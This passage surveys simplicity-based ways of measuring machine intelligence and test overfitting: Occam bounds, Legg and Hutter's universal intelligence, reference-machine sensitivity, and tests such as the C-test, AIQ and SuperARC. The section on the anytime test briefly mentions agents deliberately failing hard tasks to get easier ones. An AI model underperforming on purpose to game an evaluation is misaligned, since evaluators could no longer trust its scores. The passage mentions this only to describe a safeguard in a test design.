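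Arora and Zhang applied the method to two networks that label photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They used top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses, with 50,000 test images and a confidence level of 95%. Their theorem gives a somewhat tighter limit than the formula above because it uses the fact that low error rates vary less from sample to sample.

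| Network | Test error | Description length | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, earlier methods taken as known | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| ResNet-152, everything explained | 4.49% | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| DenseNet-264, earlier methods taken as known | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% |
| DenseNet-264, everything explained | 5.29% | 741 bits | 9.55% |

The "earlier methods" are those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its developers worked with the 2010 data, so their methods may have been independent of the 2012 test, but Arora and Zhang aren't certain of this and give both figures. They also had to decide how many bits to count for English text, and used one bit per character in the table. At ten bits per word, the full ResNet description grows to 1,032 bits and the limit rises to 9.49%.

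These limits are loose, but they rule out the worst case for ImageNet. Tens of thousands of papers had used the dataset, and in theory, adaptive overfitting could have made its test set worthless. But a network whose true error is below 10% has not merely memorised the test.

Weighting by simplicity would be harder to apply to a large language model. "Train on a crawl of the web" is a short instruction, but it counts as a complete description only if the crawl predates the test. A later crawl might include the test problems, and the length of the description would then have to include the information they supplied. The method therefore seems best suited to cases where the training data is older than the test, where there is also the least reason to worry about contamination.

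### Simplicity in explanations of a score

A related argument applies Occam's razor to explanations of a score, favouring the shorter of two that fit the results equally well. "The system can add" is shorter than "the system can add except in the untested cases", so it seems the better explanation of a perfect score.

Legg and Hutter, who proposed the simplicity-weighted measure of intelligence described below, give a standard example of this reasoning in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. People reject this formula because it is needlessly complicated, and intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer.

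For test scores, the strength of the simplicity argument depends on how many bits it takes to specify the exceptions. Singling out an arbitrary set of 200 problems among a billion takes about 4,700 bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, it is too improbable to take seriously that a system succeeds on exactly those 200 problems by coincidence. But if the 200 problems are in a public file, the explanation "the system has memorised that file" is much shorter. It therefore remains plausible, and it also supplies a mechanism. This makes the simplicity argument stronger when the evaluators kept the problems secret than when they published them.

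It does even less to separate "can do mathematics" from "can do short, self-contained problems of a sort common on the web", since neither is much longer than the other. Which description is shorter also depends on the language. In English, "grue" needs a definition that mentions green, blue and a time *t*. In a language with basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until *t* and green afterwards), "green" would need the longer definition. This dependence on language also causes the most serious problem for the measure that weights tasks by simplicity.

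### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a task in which the agent acts, observes the results and receives reward. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two actions, "up" and "down". In round *k*, it earns 2^(−*k*) if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. An agent that alternates earns every reward, while one that always chooses "up" earns none.

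Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise they include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Games of chance qualify, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result.

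K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most irregular strings of that length can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. The weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

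The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Any equal weight above zero would give an infinite total, and a weight of zero would give every agent a score of zero. The weights must also approach zero as complexity grows, since only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length. A measure could meet these requirements and still give the most weight to 500-bit environments. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to the simplest environments because of how they think an intelligent agent handles uncertainty. An agent in an unknown environment has to guess which of the many environments consistent with its observations it is in, and they think an intelligent agent will favour the simpler guesses. A test should reward that habit on average, even though it sometimes fails.

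Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, but Legg and Hutter would not call that intelligence.

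Complexity is different from difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to models of the environment, not to the strategies that succeed in it.

### Which environments decide the score

Under this weighting, specialising in a few complex tasks adds almost nothing to an agent's score. If a developer trains an agent on ten hand-picked environments of 40 bits each, and it earns the full reward in all ten and nothing elsewhere, its score is 10 × 2^(−40), or about 9 × 10^(−12). Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but it can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight. A crude learner that only records which actions have earned rewards would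 score higher.

An agent that specialises in the simplest tasks fares differently. A toy list with one environment of each length from two bits upwards illustrates this.

| Length of environment | Weight | Share of the attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 50% |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 25% |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 12.5% |
| All longer ones together | 1/16 | 12.5% |

An agent that is perfect in the first three environments and earns nothing in the rest gets 87.5% of the attainable score. An agent that fails those three but masters all the others, which are harder and infinite in number, gets 12.5%. Most people would call the second agent more general, but the measure ranks the first far ahead.

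Starting the list at 20 bits instead of two would not help, because the first three environments would again carry 87.5% of the total. The toy list does exaggerate the problem, because a real reference machine has many more long programs than short ones, which spreads the weight more widely. If there were about 2^*n*/*n*² different environments of each length *n*, some 5,900 environments of 20 bits or fewer would carry 92% of the weight. That is a much broader test than three environments, but 20 bits is too few to store three letters of ordinary computer text. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who works on intelligence tests for machines, has objected that tiny environments dominate the measure.

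*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) states that, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. In this respect, universal intelligence resembles a very large benchmark. A few lucky actions in simple environments can count for more than skilful play in all the very difficult ones.

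A finite lookup table could therefore score almost as well as the best possible agent by copying that agent's behaviour for long enough in the environments that carry nearly all the weight. Legg and Hutter see no reason to deny a high score to an absurdly large table if it succeeds across a huge range of environments. Their reply is fair, because such a table would succeed on far more than one published test. But accepting it means that a high score need not reflect any ability to cope with environments outside the heavily weighted set.

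Hibbard also doubts that Occam's razor applies to environments. The razor is a rule for preferring short answers, but in this measure the programs are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, and there is a case for giving those more weight. On the other side, he notes that random coin flips are more likely to spell out a short program than a long one, and that a tester may want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur. The choice seems to depend on what the score is for. If an agent will mostly meet simple environments, the weighting gives a sensible forecast of its success, but it hides most of the relevant information about how far the agent's abilities extend.

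The problem is worse for tasks that people pay for. Describing contract law or a hospital to a computer with no built-in knowledge would take millions of bits. Weighting by simplicity would therefore make all of medicine and engineering combined a negligible part of the score, just as it does Deep Blue's chess. An agent that did well in the simple environments might be able to learn those subjects, but we could not tell from its score.

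### Kolmogorov complexity has no general algorithm

No program can calculate K for every string. One could run all short programs to see which produce a given string, but some never stop, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the string. A search can therefore show that K is at most, say, 50 bits, but it usually can't show that no shorter program exists.

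Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which need not be a practical test. They compare it to randomness, defined as the absence of any pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for a long list of them. If they defined randomness as passing that list, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed every check. Benchmarks are much like that list, which is a good reason to keep an ideal distinct from the tests for it. But anyone who measures an agent must use a finite sample of environments, and then the problems of leaked tests and lucky winners return.

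One usable replacement for K is Levin's Kt, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps then counts as 60 bits, while a 50-bit program that produces the same output in 32 steps counts as 55. Kt is computable because the time penalty limits how long the search must run each program. Legg and Hutter also find it more intuitive, since people would hardly call a process simple if it took enormously long to run. However, Kt still depends on the reference machine, and the usual guarantee about switching machines also requires that the machines can simulate each other efficiently. Several later intelligence tests use similar approximations.

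### The choice of reference machine

Any universal machine can imitate any other given the right program. If that program is *c* bits long, switching machines raises K by at most *c* bits, whatever the object. A difference of 20 bits has no practical effect for a billion-bit string, but K is in the exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

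Changes of this size can reverse rankings. Suppose one agent succeeds only in environment A and another only in B. If A takes 10 bits and B takes 20, the first agent scores 1,024 times as much as the second. On another machine, A might take 20 bits and B 10, and the second agent would be ahead by the same factor.

Hibbard shows how extremely the choice of universal machine can skew the weights. For any chosen environment, he constructs a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, while every program for any other environment starts with a long run of zeros. The chosen environment gets a weight of one half, and with a run of 21 zeros, all the others together get less than a millionth. If the chosen environment were chess, Deep Blue would score close to the highest that any agent could achieve.

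*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives stronger results about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight based on its complexity, updates the weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence if the test and the agent use the same reference machine.

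One of their constructions, the "dogmatic prior", works for any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". Leike and Hutter design an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses left but gives zero reward forever once it presses right. They then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, about 99% in one version. AIXI will keep pressing left as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. It never learns that pressing right wouldn't end its rewards, because it would have to press right to find out.

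AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses a different machine from its own. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a machine that suits it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", which carries some weight because Hutter co-wrote the original definition.

A bad choice of machine does less harm when a system only has to predict a sequence. The system sees the next item whether or not its last guess was right, so the bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts, however, can avoid the experiences that would correct it.

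Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", under which all policies score the same. Their machine gives equal weight to every version of each environment produced by scrambling what the actions mean, so that on average no action is better than another. They concede this machine is unnatural. It works only for an agent with a fixed lifespan of *m* steps, and every program on it must be longer than *m* bits.

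The usual reply, suggested by that concession, is to allow only natural reference machines. Legg and Hutter propose limiting the machine's own complexity, for example by counting its states and symbols. They expect switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In an earlier version of their proposal, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they say the switch could matter a good deal for agents less complex than the machine. Hibbard would use an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, arguing that people describe the physical world mostly with numbers. He would also set a minimum and a maximum program length, so that the set of environments is finite and the tester can give the longer ones as much weight as desired.

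These restrictions would exclude the machine that makes chess a one-bit program. They don't identify a single correct machine, and Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that no answer to that problem was in sight. The two sides' arguments are compatible, because extreme machines can drastically reorder agents even if ordinary ones rank them similarly. Neither proof shows how much the rankings of real AI systems would vary between ordinary programming languages, which is an empirical question. A tester should at least choose the machine before seeing the agents, because a tester who chose it afterwards could pick one that suits a favoured agent.

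Another possible reply is to measure complexity relative to background knowledge. K(μ | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when the machine can also consult a body of information *b*. Arora and Zhang do something similar for systems, since their referee already knows the science of the day and a description can refer him to a book by its ISBN and page number. If *b* included an encyclopedia and a library of software, chess might take 30 bits instead of several thousand, and tasks that matter to people would gain weight relative to arbitrary toy games. The choice of machine would also matter less, at least among machines that *b* describes, because a program could switch to another machine by pointing to its description. But a pointer might still take 20 bits, and somebody would have to choose what *b* contains.

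### Hibbard's no-free-lunch result

Simplicity weighting is sensitive to the choice of machine, but weighting all environments equally can erase the differences between agents' scores. Hibbard's no-free-lunch result shows this for finite-state environments that never return to an earlier state. He gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states and uses the same schedule for weighting early and late rewards in each. Every agent's measured intelligence then equals the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a chess champion and a random number generator both score ½.

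The proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward that follows one particular action in one particular state. An agent cannot tell them apart until it takes that action in that state, and because states never repeat, it gets only one chance. Each environment in which the action is rewarded has an equally weighted counterpart in which it isn't, so past rewards provide no information about future ones. Hibbard notes that states may well never repeat in the physical world, since the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to exactly the same state.

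Some critics have used Wolpert's original theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments equally. Hibbard's result supports them, and he concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past. Weighting by Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to do that, since agents can more easily learn an environment that a short program generates. But Hibbard's example of the chess machine shows that program length alone does not guarantee this predictability. The tester still has to decide which regularities count as simple, and Hibbard thinks that decision ultimately rests on human experience of the physical world.

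### Bennett's alternative to simplicity

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, rejects the assumption that simplicity helps systems generalise. Bennett argues that a rule's simplicity depends on how it is written, while how well it generalises depends on what it does. In a language with a separate symbol for every possible fact, every rule could be written with one symbol. All rules would then be equally simple, but some would still generalise better than others.

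Bennett recommends choosing the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that constrains behaviour no more than necessary. He illustrates this with chess in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). A learner who has watched some games could memorise each one move by move or work out the rules. The rules are the weaker choice because they apply to every game of chess, not just the ones the learner watched. Formally, a rule is a set of facts, and its weakness is the number of larger, consistent sets of facts that contain it. If the vocabulary of facts is finite, a computer can count these sets, so weakness is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

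According to Bennett, his earlier work proved that choosing the weakest rule is necessary and sufficient for learning from as few examples as possible, and that choosing the simplest rule is neither. He also reports experiments in which weak rules improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over simple ones.

Bennett accepts that simple rules tend to generalise well in practice, but he attributes this to confounding. People picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people, mostly because their injuries caused both the ambulance ride and the death. He argues that versatility similarly leads to both short descriptions and good generalisation. Engineers design programming languages so that widely useful operations are short, and natural selection favours organisms that represent adaptable behaviour efficiently.

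The explanation is plausible, and it fits the Occam bound better than it may seem to. The bound holds for any language that researchers fix in advance, so its proof doesn't assume that simplicity causes success. The bound also allows for a very complex system that generalises well, and Bennett's claim that simplicity is unnecessary requires nothing more.

Bennett's claim to have found an objective replacement is less secure. His proofs assume that all tasks expressible in a given vocabulary are equally likely, which he justifies by saying that the environment does not favor any goal. He acknowledges that the results are meaningful only if his formalism reflects reality. Real tasks may well not be equally likely. A tester who applies the method must also choose a finite vocabulary of facts, which raises much the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine, because the vocabulary determines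 which rules count as weak.

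## Intelligence tests that put the simplicity idea into practice

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so an intelligence test based on it needs a computable substitute and a finite set of problems. Researchers have built such tests since the late 1990s and given them to people, small learning programs and, more recently, large language models.

### Letter series graded by complexity

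José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published the earliest of these tests, the C-test, in 1998. The test-taker sees the start of a series of letters and has to give the next letter, as in some IQ tests. In one example from *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), the series "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a difficulty of 9. Another example, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between a series that moves forward two letters at a time and one that moves back one letter at a time, so the next letter is "g".

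The difficulty of a series is its Kt, Levin's computable replacement for K. Hernández-Orallo used a very simple machine with three registers, each holding one letter. A computer can find Kt by trying every program up to a given length, but this soon takes an enormous amount of computation. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion programs.

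The examiner scores the test by multiplying the share of correct answers at each difficulty *h* by *h*^*e* and adding up the results. With *e* = 0, all difficulty levels count equally, and with *e* = 1, level 14 counts twice as much as level 7. A few very easy problems therefore cannot dominate the total, as they can in Legg and Hutter's measure.

In preliminary trials, people's success rates fell as the calculated difficulty rose, and their performance correlated with their scores on ordinary IQ tests. These results are good evidence for the difficulty scale because Hernández-Orallo calculated it without using data on what people find hard. The trials do not show that a high score would mean the same thing for a machine.

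### A short program with an ordinary IQ

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines of Perl that reached ordinary human scores on IQ tests. It used methods for common types of question, such as continuing a series of numbers. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) concluded that IQ tests did not work for machines at that stage of AI, because fairly simple specialised programs could cheat on them.

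A specialised program could also score highly on the C-test, although the test's difficulty scale has a mathematical basis that IQ tests lack. The program could try all the short programs for the three-register machine until it found one that reproduced the given letters, then let that program continue the series. The examiner rates the difficulty of the problems in essentially the same way. With enough computing time, the specialised program could solve every series, but it couldn't read a sentence or find its way out of a room. Even a sound measure of difficulty therefore doesn't show whether a system that solves the problems can do anything else.

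In a related objection, Legg and Veness argue that the C-test is an incomplete test of intelligence because test-takers only have to make predictions and never have to try actions and see what happens.

### The anytime test and its human test-takers

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their anytime test to include actions and rewards. They wanted it to work for any person, animal or machine, at any level of ability and any speed. They also wanted an examiner to be able to stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

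The test starts with simple environments and adapts to the test-taker's level. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure and gives complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter did. Each environment must respond quickly to actions, distinguish between agents and have balanced rewards, so that no agent gains just from the choice of environments. *AIXI-style IQ tests*, a forum post about the proposal, adds that rules stop agents from deliberately failing hard tasks to get easy ones.

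The test also excludes environments in which a single mistake ends the agent's influence over its rewards. This removes traps like the one in Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" example, where pressing the wrong button ends all rewards. A commenter on the forum objected that an agent trained to do well on such a test would never learn to consider fatal mistakes. The post's author replied that games with fatal mistakes take too long to learn. For example, if "dying" gives a constant reward of 1 and surviving gives either −1 or 10, an agent that gets −1 the first time it survives may settle for dying and take a long time to discover the 10. Excluding these environments makes a short test possible, but the scores then measure performance only in environments where agents can recover from their errors.

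Prototypes of these tests followed, and Insa Cabrera (2011) set a condition for their success in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo. When people and an AI algorithm take the same test, the gap between their scores should match the real difference expected in their intelligence. The algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and updates the table as it receives rewards.

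According to Legg and Veness, the published experiments used environments with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. Reward and punishment moved through the states along a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. In these experiments, people did no better than the Q-learning algorithm.

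This result counts against the test under Insa Cabrera's condition. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random structure suited algorithms better than people. Someone moving between arbitrary states can't use much of what they know about objects, language or other people, while an algorithm can record what matters in a small table. The experiment shows that a test whose tasks come from a general theory can still miss most of the difference between a person and a very limited program.

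### Random programs as test problems

Legg and Veness took a different approach with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Instead of calculating each environment's complexity, they generate environments by choosing programs at random, bit by bit. A program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs appear more often, and a plain average already weights environments by simplicity:

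AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(pᵢ, π)

Here V(pᵢ, π) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with the *i*th of N random programs. The method takes little computation, but it gives only the length of one program for each environment, and that program may not be the shortest.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight commands. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. In each round, the program can read the agent's actions so far, and it writes an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Some programs would run forever, so Legg and Veness discard any that take more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% stay within that limit. They run each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

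They tested several learning agents, most of them on 10,000 environments. Over 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest. Above it came an agent that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores what it observes, then Q-learning and two refinements of it. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead, scored highest. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did relatively worse because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order. An agent's rank can therefore depend on how long it has to learn.

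The results also bear on two objections to universal intelligence. One is that tiny environments dominate the score. Nearly 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, and Legg and Veness found many environments of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. The other objection is that the score depends on the choice of reference machine. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. But these were small changes to one language, and they call their evidence a single data point. It suggests that a natural machine can give sensible rankings, but doesn't show that two quite different natural machines would give similar ones.

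The check on the ranking is also fairly weak. Legg and Veness judged the test by whether the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and the top scorer was an approximation of the agent that is optimal under the theory behind the test. They tried many settings for each agent and reported the best, although luck could have had little effect across 10,000 environments. No people took the test, so it has no equivalent of the awkward comparison between people and Q-learning.

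### Hibbard's tests without a ceiling

A finite set of environments can't show which of two agents is better if both earn the full reward in all of them, just as a saturated benchmark can't separate the leading systems. Hibbard made this objection to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's measure in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*. Legg and Hutter's measure counts rewards from the first step, so Hibbard also wanted to give agents time to learn.

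Hibbard's alternative is an endless series of levels based on a guessing game. In each round, an "evader" and a predictor each produce a 0 or a 1, and the predictor wins if the two match. The evader is a machine with a limited number of internal states. A one-state evader can only play 0 every time, play 1 every time, copy the predictor's last choice or play the opposite of it. The predictor passes against an evader if, from some point on, it guesses every move correctly. Its intelligence is the largest *m* for which it passes against all evaders with at most *m* states.

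For every level *m*, there is a predictor that learns to predict any evader with up to *m* states. It lists and simulates all of these evaders, and follows the first on the list that fits the moves so far. Each error rules out at least one evader, and since the list is finite, the errors eventually stop. Reversing this predictor's outputs produces an evader that learns to beat every predictor with up to *m* states. Every agent with finitely many states therefore fails at some level, though each level has an agent that can pass it.

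Hibbard measures difficulty by the number of states instead of program length, and he gives proofs but no trials. A practical test would soon become very large, because there are 512 ways to specify a two-state evader and its starting state, and about 67 million for four states. The pass rule is strict, because an agent that failed against a single two-state evader would stay at level 1 however well it did against larger ones. The test is also narrow, even without a ceiling, because an agent could reach a high level with a huge list of evaders and be unable to do anything except play this game.

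### Grading a task by its simplest adequate solution

In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo argued that Legg and Hutter's measure was not the natural extension of the C-test to interactive tasks. In the C-test, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive task, the complexity of the task and of its solution can differ greatly. Describing a maze with a million irregular rooms would take a long program, but "always turn left" might be enough to get out. Legg and Hutter's formula would give this maze almost no weight because of its long description, even though it is easy to solve.

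Hernández-Orallo proposes grading a task μ by the length of the shortest policy, or program for choosing actions, that does well enough:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

L(π) is the policy's length in bits, R is its result on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the permitted shortfall. With ε = 0.1, the maze's difficulty is the length of the shortest policy whose expected result is at least 0.9. Difficulty is lowest for tasks where any behaviour succeeds and infinite for tasks that no policy can do.

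This definition also removes the need to give hard tasks ever smaller weights to keep the total finite. An 80-bit agent can't succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, because its own program would then be a shorter adequate solution than the task's difficulty allows. Every agent's success rate therefore drops to zero above some difficulty, and an examiner can add up the rates at all levels. Hernández-Orallo suggests that stopping at 200 bits would be more than enough in practice, since searching through all policies of that length without prior knowledge is so hard.

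The length of a language model with billions of parameters sets no useful limit, so the examiner must choose where to stop and which tasks to use at each level. Hernández-Orallo gives simpler tasks more weight within a level, so the result still depends on the reference machine. If the measure also counts computing time, as the C-test does, success rates are no longer guaranteed to drop to zero.

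Finding the shortest adequate policy may take a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo replies that examiners should do this work in advance, as designers of psychological tests do when they discard items of doubtful difficulty. He thinks it is better to spend the effort on a few informative tasks than to give an agent thousands of useless ones, as AIQ may do. The note proposes a test design but reports no test results.

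### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

All the tests so far score how well an agent performs, even when it has to learn during the test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to give a system any level of skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Sanghi and Dowe's program is a clear example, since its programmers supplied the methods it needed before the test.

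Chollet also explains why people draw the wrong conclusion from such a score. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can expect that ability to help with other things. But a chess program may have acquired its skill in a way that is useless for anything else.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, he compares what a system was given with S, the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill on a task. His three main terms all use Kolmogorov complexity:

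- Priors are the share of the information in S that the system contains before training, or [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S).
- Experience is the information about S that training supplies at each step and the system does not yet have, again as a share of K(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that would still be missing for someone who had T, the shortest program that does best on the training problems, or K(S | T) / K(S).

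A task contributes more to the measure when its generalisation difficulty is high and less when the system needs a lot of priors and experience:

contribution = value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose the solution to a task takes 1,000 bits, two systems each start with 200 of them, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. One system learns the other 800 bits the first time it receives them, so its experience is 0.8 and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The other needs to receive them five times, so its experience is 4 and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 4), or about 0.12. Both end up with the same skill, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score.

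AIXI and Legg and Hutter's test share a reference machine, which in Chollet's terms is a very strong prior. But Chollet's own measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K) too, and someone has to choose its range of tasks, so the measure is more useful for guiding test design than for scoring a real system. He built his ARC puzzles on an explicit list of priors that he considers close to the ones people are born with.

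Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if the goal is a system that does one specified task. A hospital that needs a program to read X-rays, for example, has no reason to care how many X-rays the program was trained on. Learning efficiency matters when a system will face tasks that its developers did not prepare it for.

### Asking language models for the shortest program

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply the simplicity idea to language models that write code. They give a model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest program that prints it. In one example, a run of numbers from 110 to 170 in steps of three takes only 24 bits to describe, and a program for the whole 74-number sequence takes 320 bits instead of 592. A correct program proves that the sequence's complexity is at most the program's length, so a model can't get credit for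 compression it has not achieved.

They used recorded speech, human DNA and Wikipedia text, mostly in pieces of 128 bytes, along with artificial sequences from random programs in a small language of their own. They also trained two models, called SeqCoder, on up to a million of these artificial sequences and the programs that produced them. The percentages of correct programs were as follows:

| Model | Speech (8-bit) | DNA | Text | Artificial sequences |
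|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

A program that lists the numbers would always be correct, so the failures of Llama and GPT-4o include many failures to copy. In the errors Yoran and colleagues examined by hand, the models often misused an operation, for example by repeating a number too many times. Of the correct programs the researchers checked for speech, DNA and text, more than 95% just copied the input. On average, both models' correct programs were longer than the same sequences compressed with gzip.

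SeqCoder-8B's correct programs for artificial sequences were only 56% as long as the gzip versions, but it almost never produced a correct program for speech, DNA or text. Its score therefore supports claim 2, success on new problems of the same kind, but not claim 3. Chollet would attribute its skill to a million training examples rather than to intelligence. Developers can train a model on the process that generates a test's problems, even if an unlimited supply of new problems prevents the model from memorising the test.

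The scores date from March 2025, so they don't show what models can do in late 2026. The newest model in the paper, OpenAI's o1-mini from 2024, did about as well overall as GPT-4o.

### SuperARC

*SuperARC*, an article by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues that *Nature Communications* accepted in May 2026, reports results for more recent models. The researchers estimate complexity by running a very large number of small programs and recording which short strings the programs produce, a step they call CTM. For a longer string, they split it into blocks and combine the estimates, a step they call BDM.

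The main test asks a model for a formula that reproduces a short binary sequence. Copying the sequence earns at most a hundredth of the credit for a proper formula, and listing the positions of the 1s earns at most a tenth. The score also depends on how much the answer compresses the sequence. On 100 sequences, the results included these:

| Model | Proper formula | Positions of 1s | Copy | Wrong | Score |
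|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give their own CTM/BDM method a score of 1.000. They conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and that newer versions often do worse than older ones. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) had already reported such declines in earlier models.

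These conclusions go beyond the evidence. CTM/BDM gets a perfect score by design, and it also supplies the complexity estimates used to score every system. This is much like testing AIXI on its own reference machine. The penalty for copying is also hard to reconcile with Kolmogorov's definition, since copying is the best possible answer for a sequence with no shorter description.

The models did much better when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas and argue for counting only binary sequences. Memorisation is a reasonable suspicion, but whole-number sequences may also be easier to describe with a formula. Excluding them because the models did well on them risks assuming the conclusion that the test is meant to check.

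The zeros are the strangest result. ChatGPT-4o-Mini copied all 100 sequences correctly, so its successors are unlikely to have failed because they couldn't reproduce a short string. They may have tried real formulas and got them wrong, which earns less than copying, or the prompts or marking may have affected them differently. Researchers would need to examine the answers, not just the scores, before treating the decline as a loss of ability. The newest models in the comparison date from late 2025.

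## Experiments with new and altered test problems

A low score on an unusual test, such as leading models' scores of zero on SuperARC, is hard to interpret because the test differs from familiar ones in many ways at once. Researchers can learn more by keeping the system fixed and changing the test in a known way. They can test claim 2 with new problems of the same kind, and claim 3 by changing the wording, length or language of the problems.

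### New problems from the same source

Kaggle competitions, with their separate public and final rankings, come close to the cleanest version of this experiment. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Overfitting could in theory be far worse, but Kaggle entrants have a reason to guard against it. Only the hidden problems decide their final ranking, whereas researchers using an ordinary academic benchmark publish the same score they watched during development.

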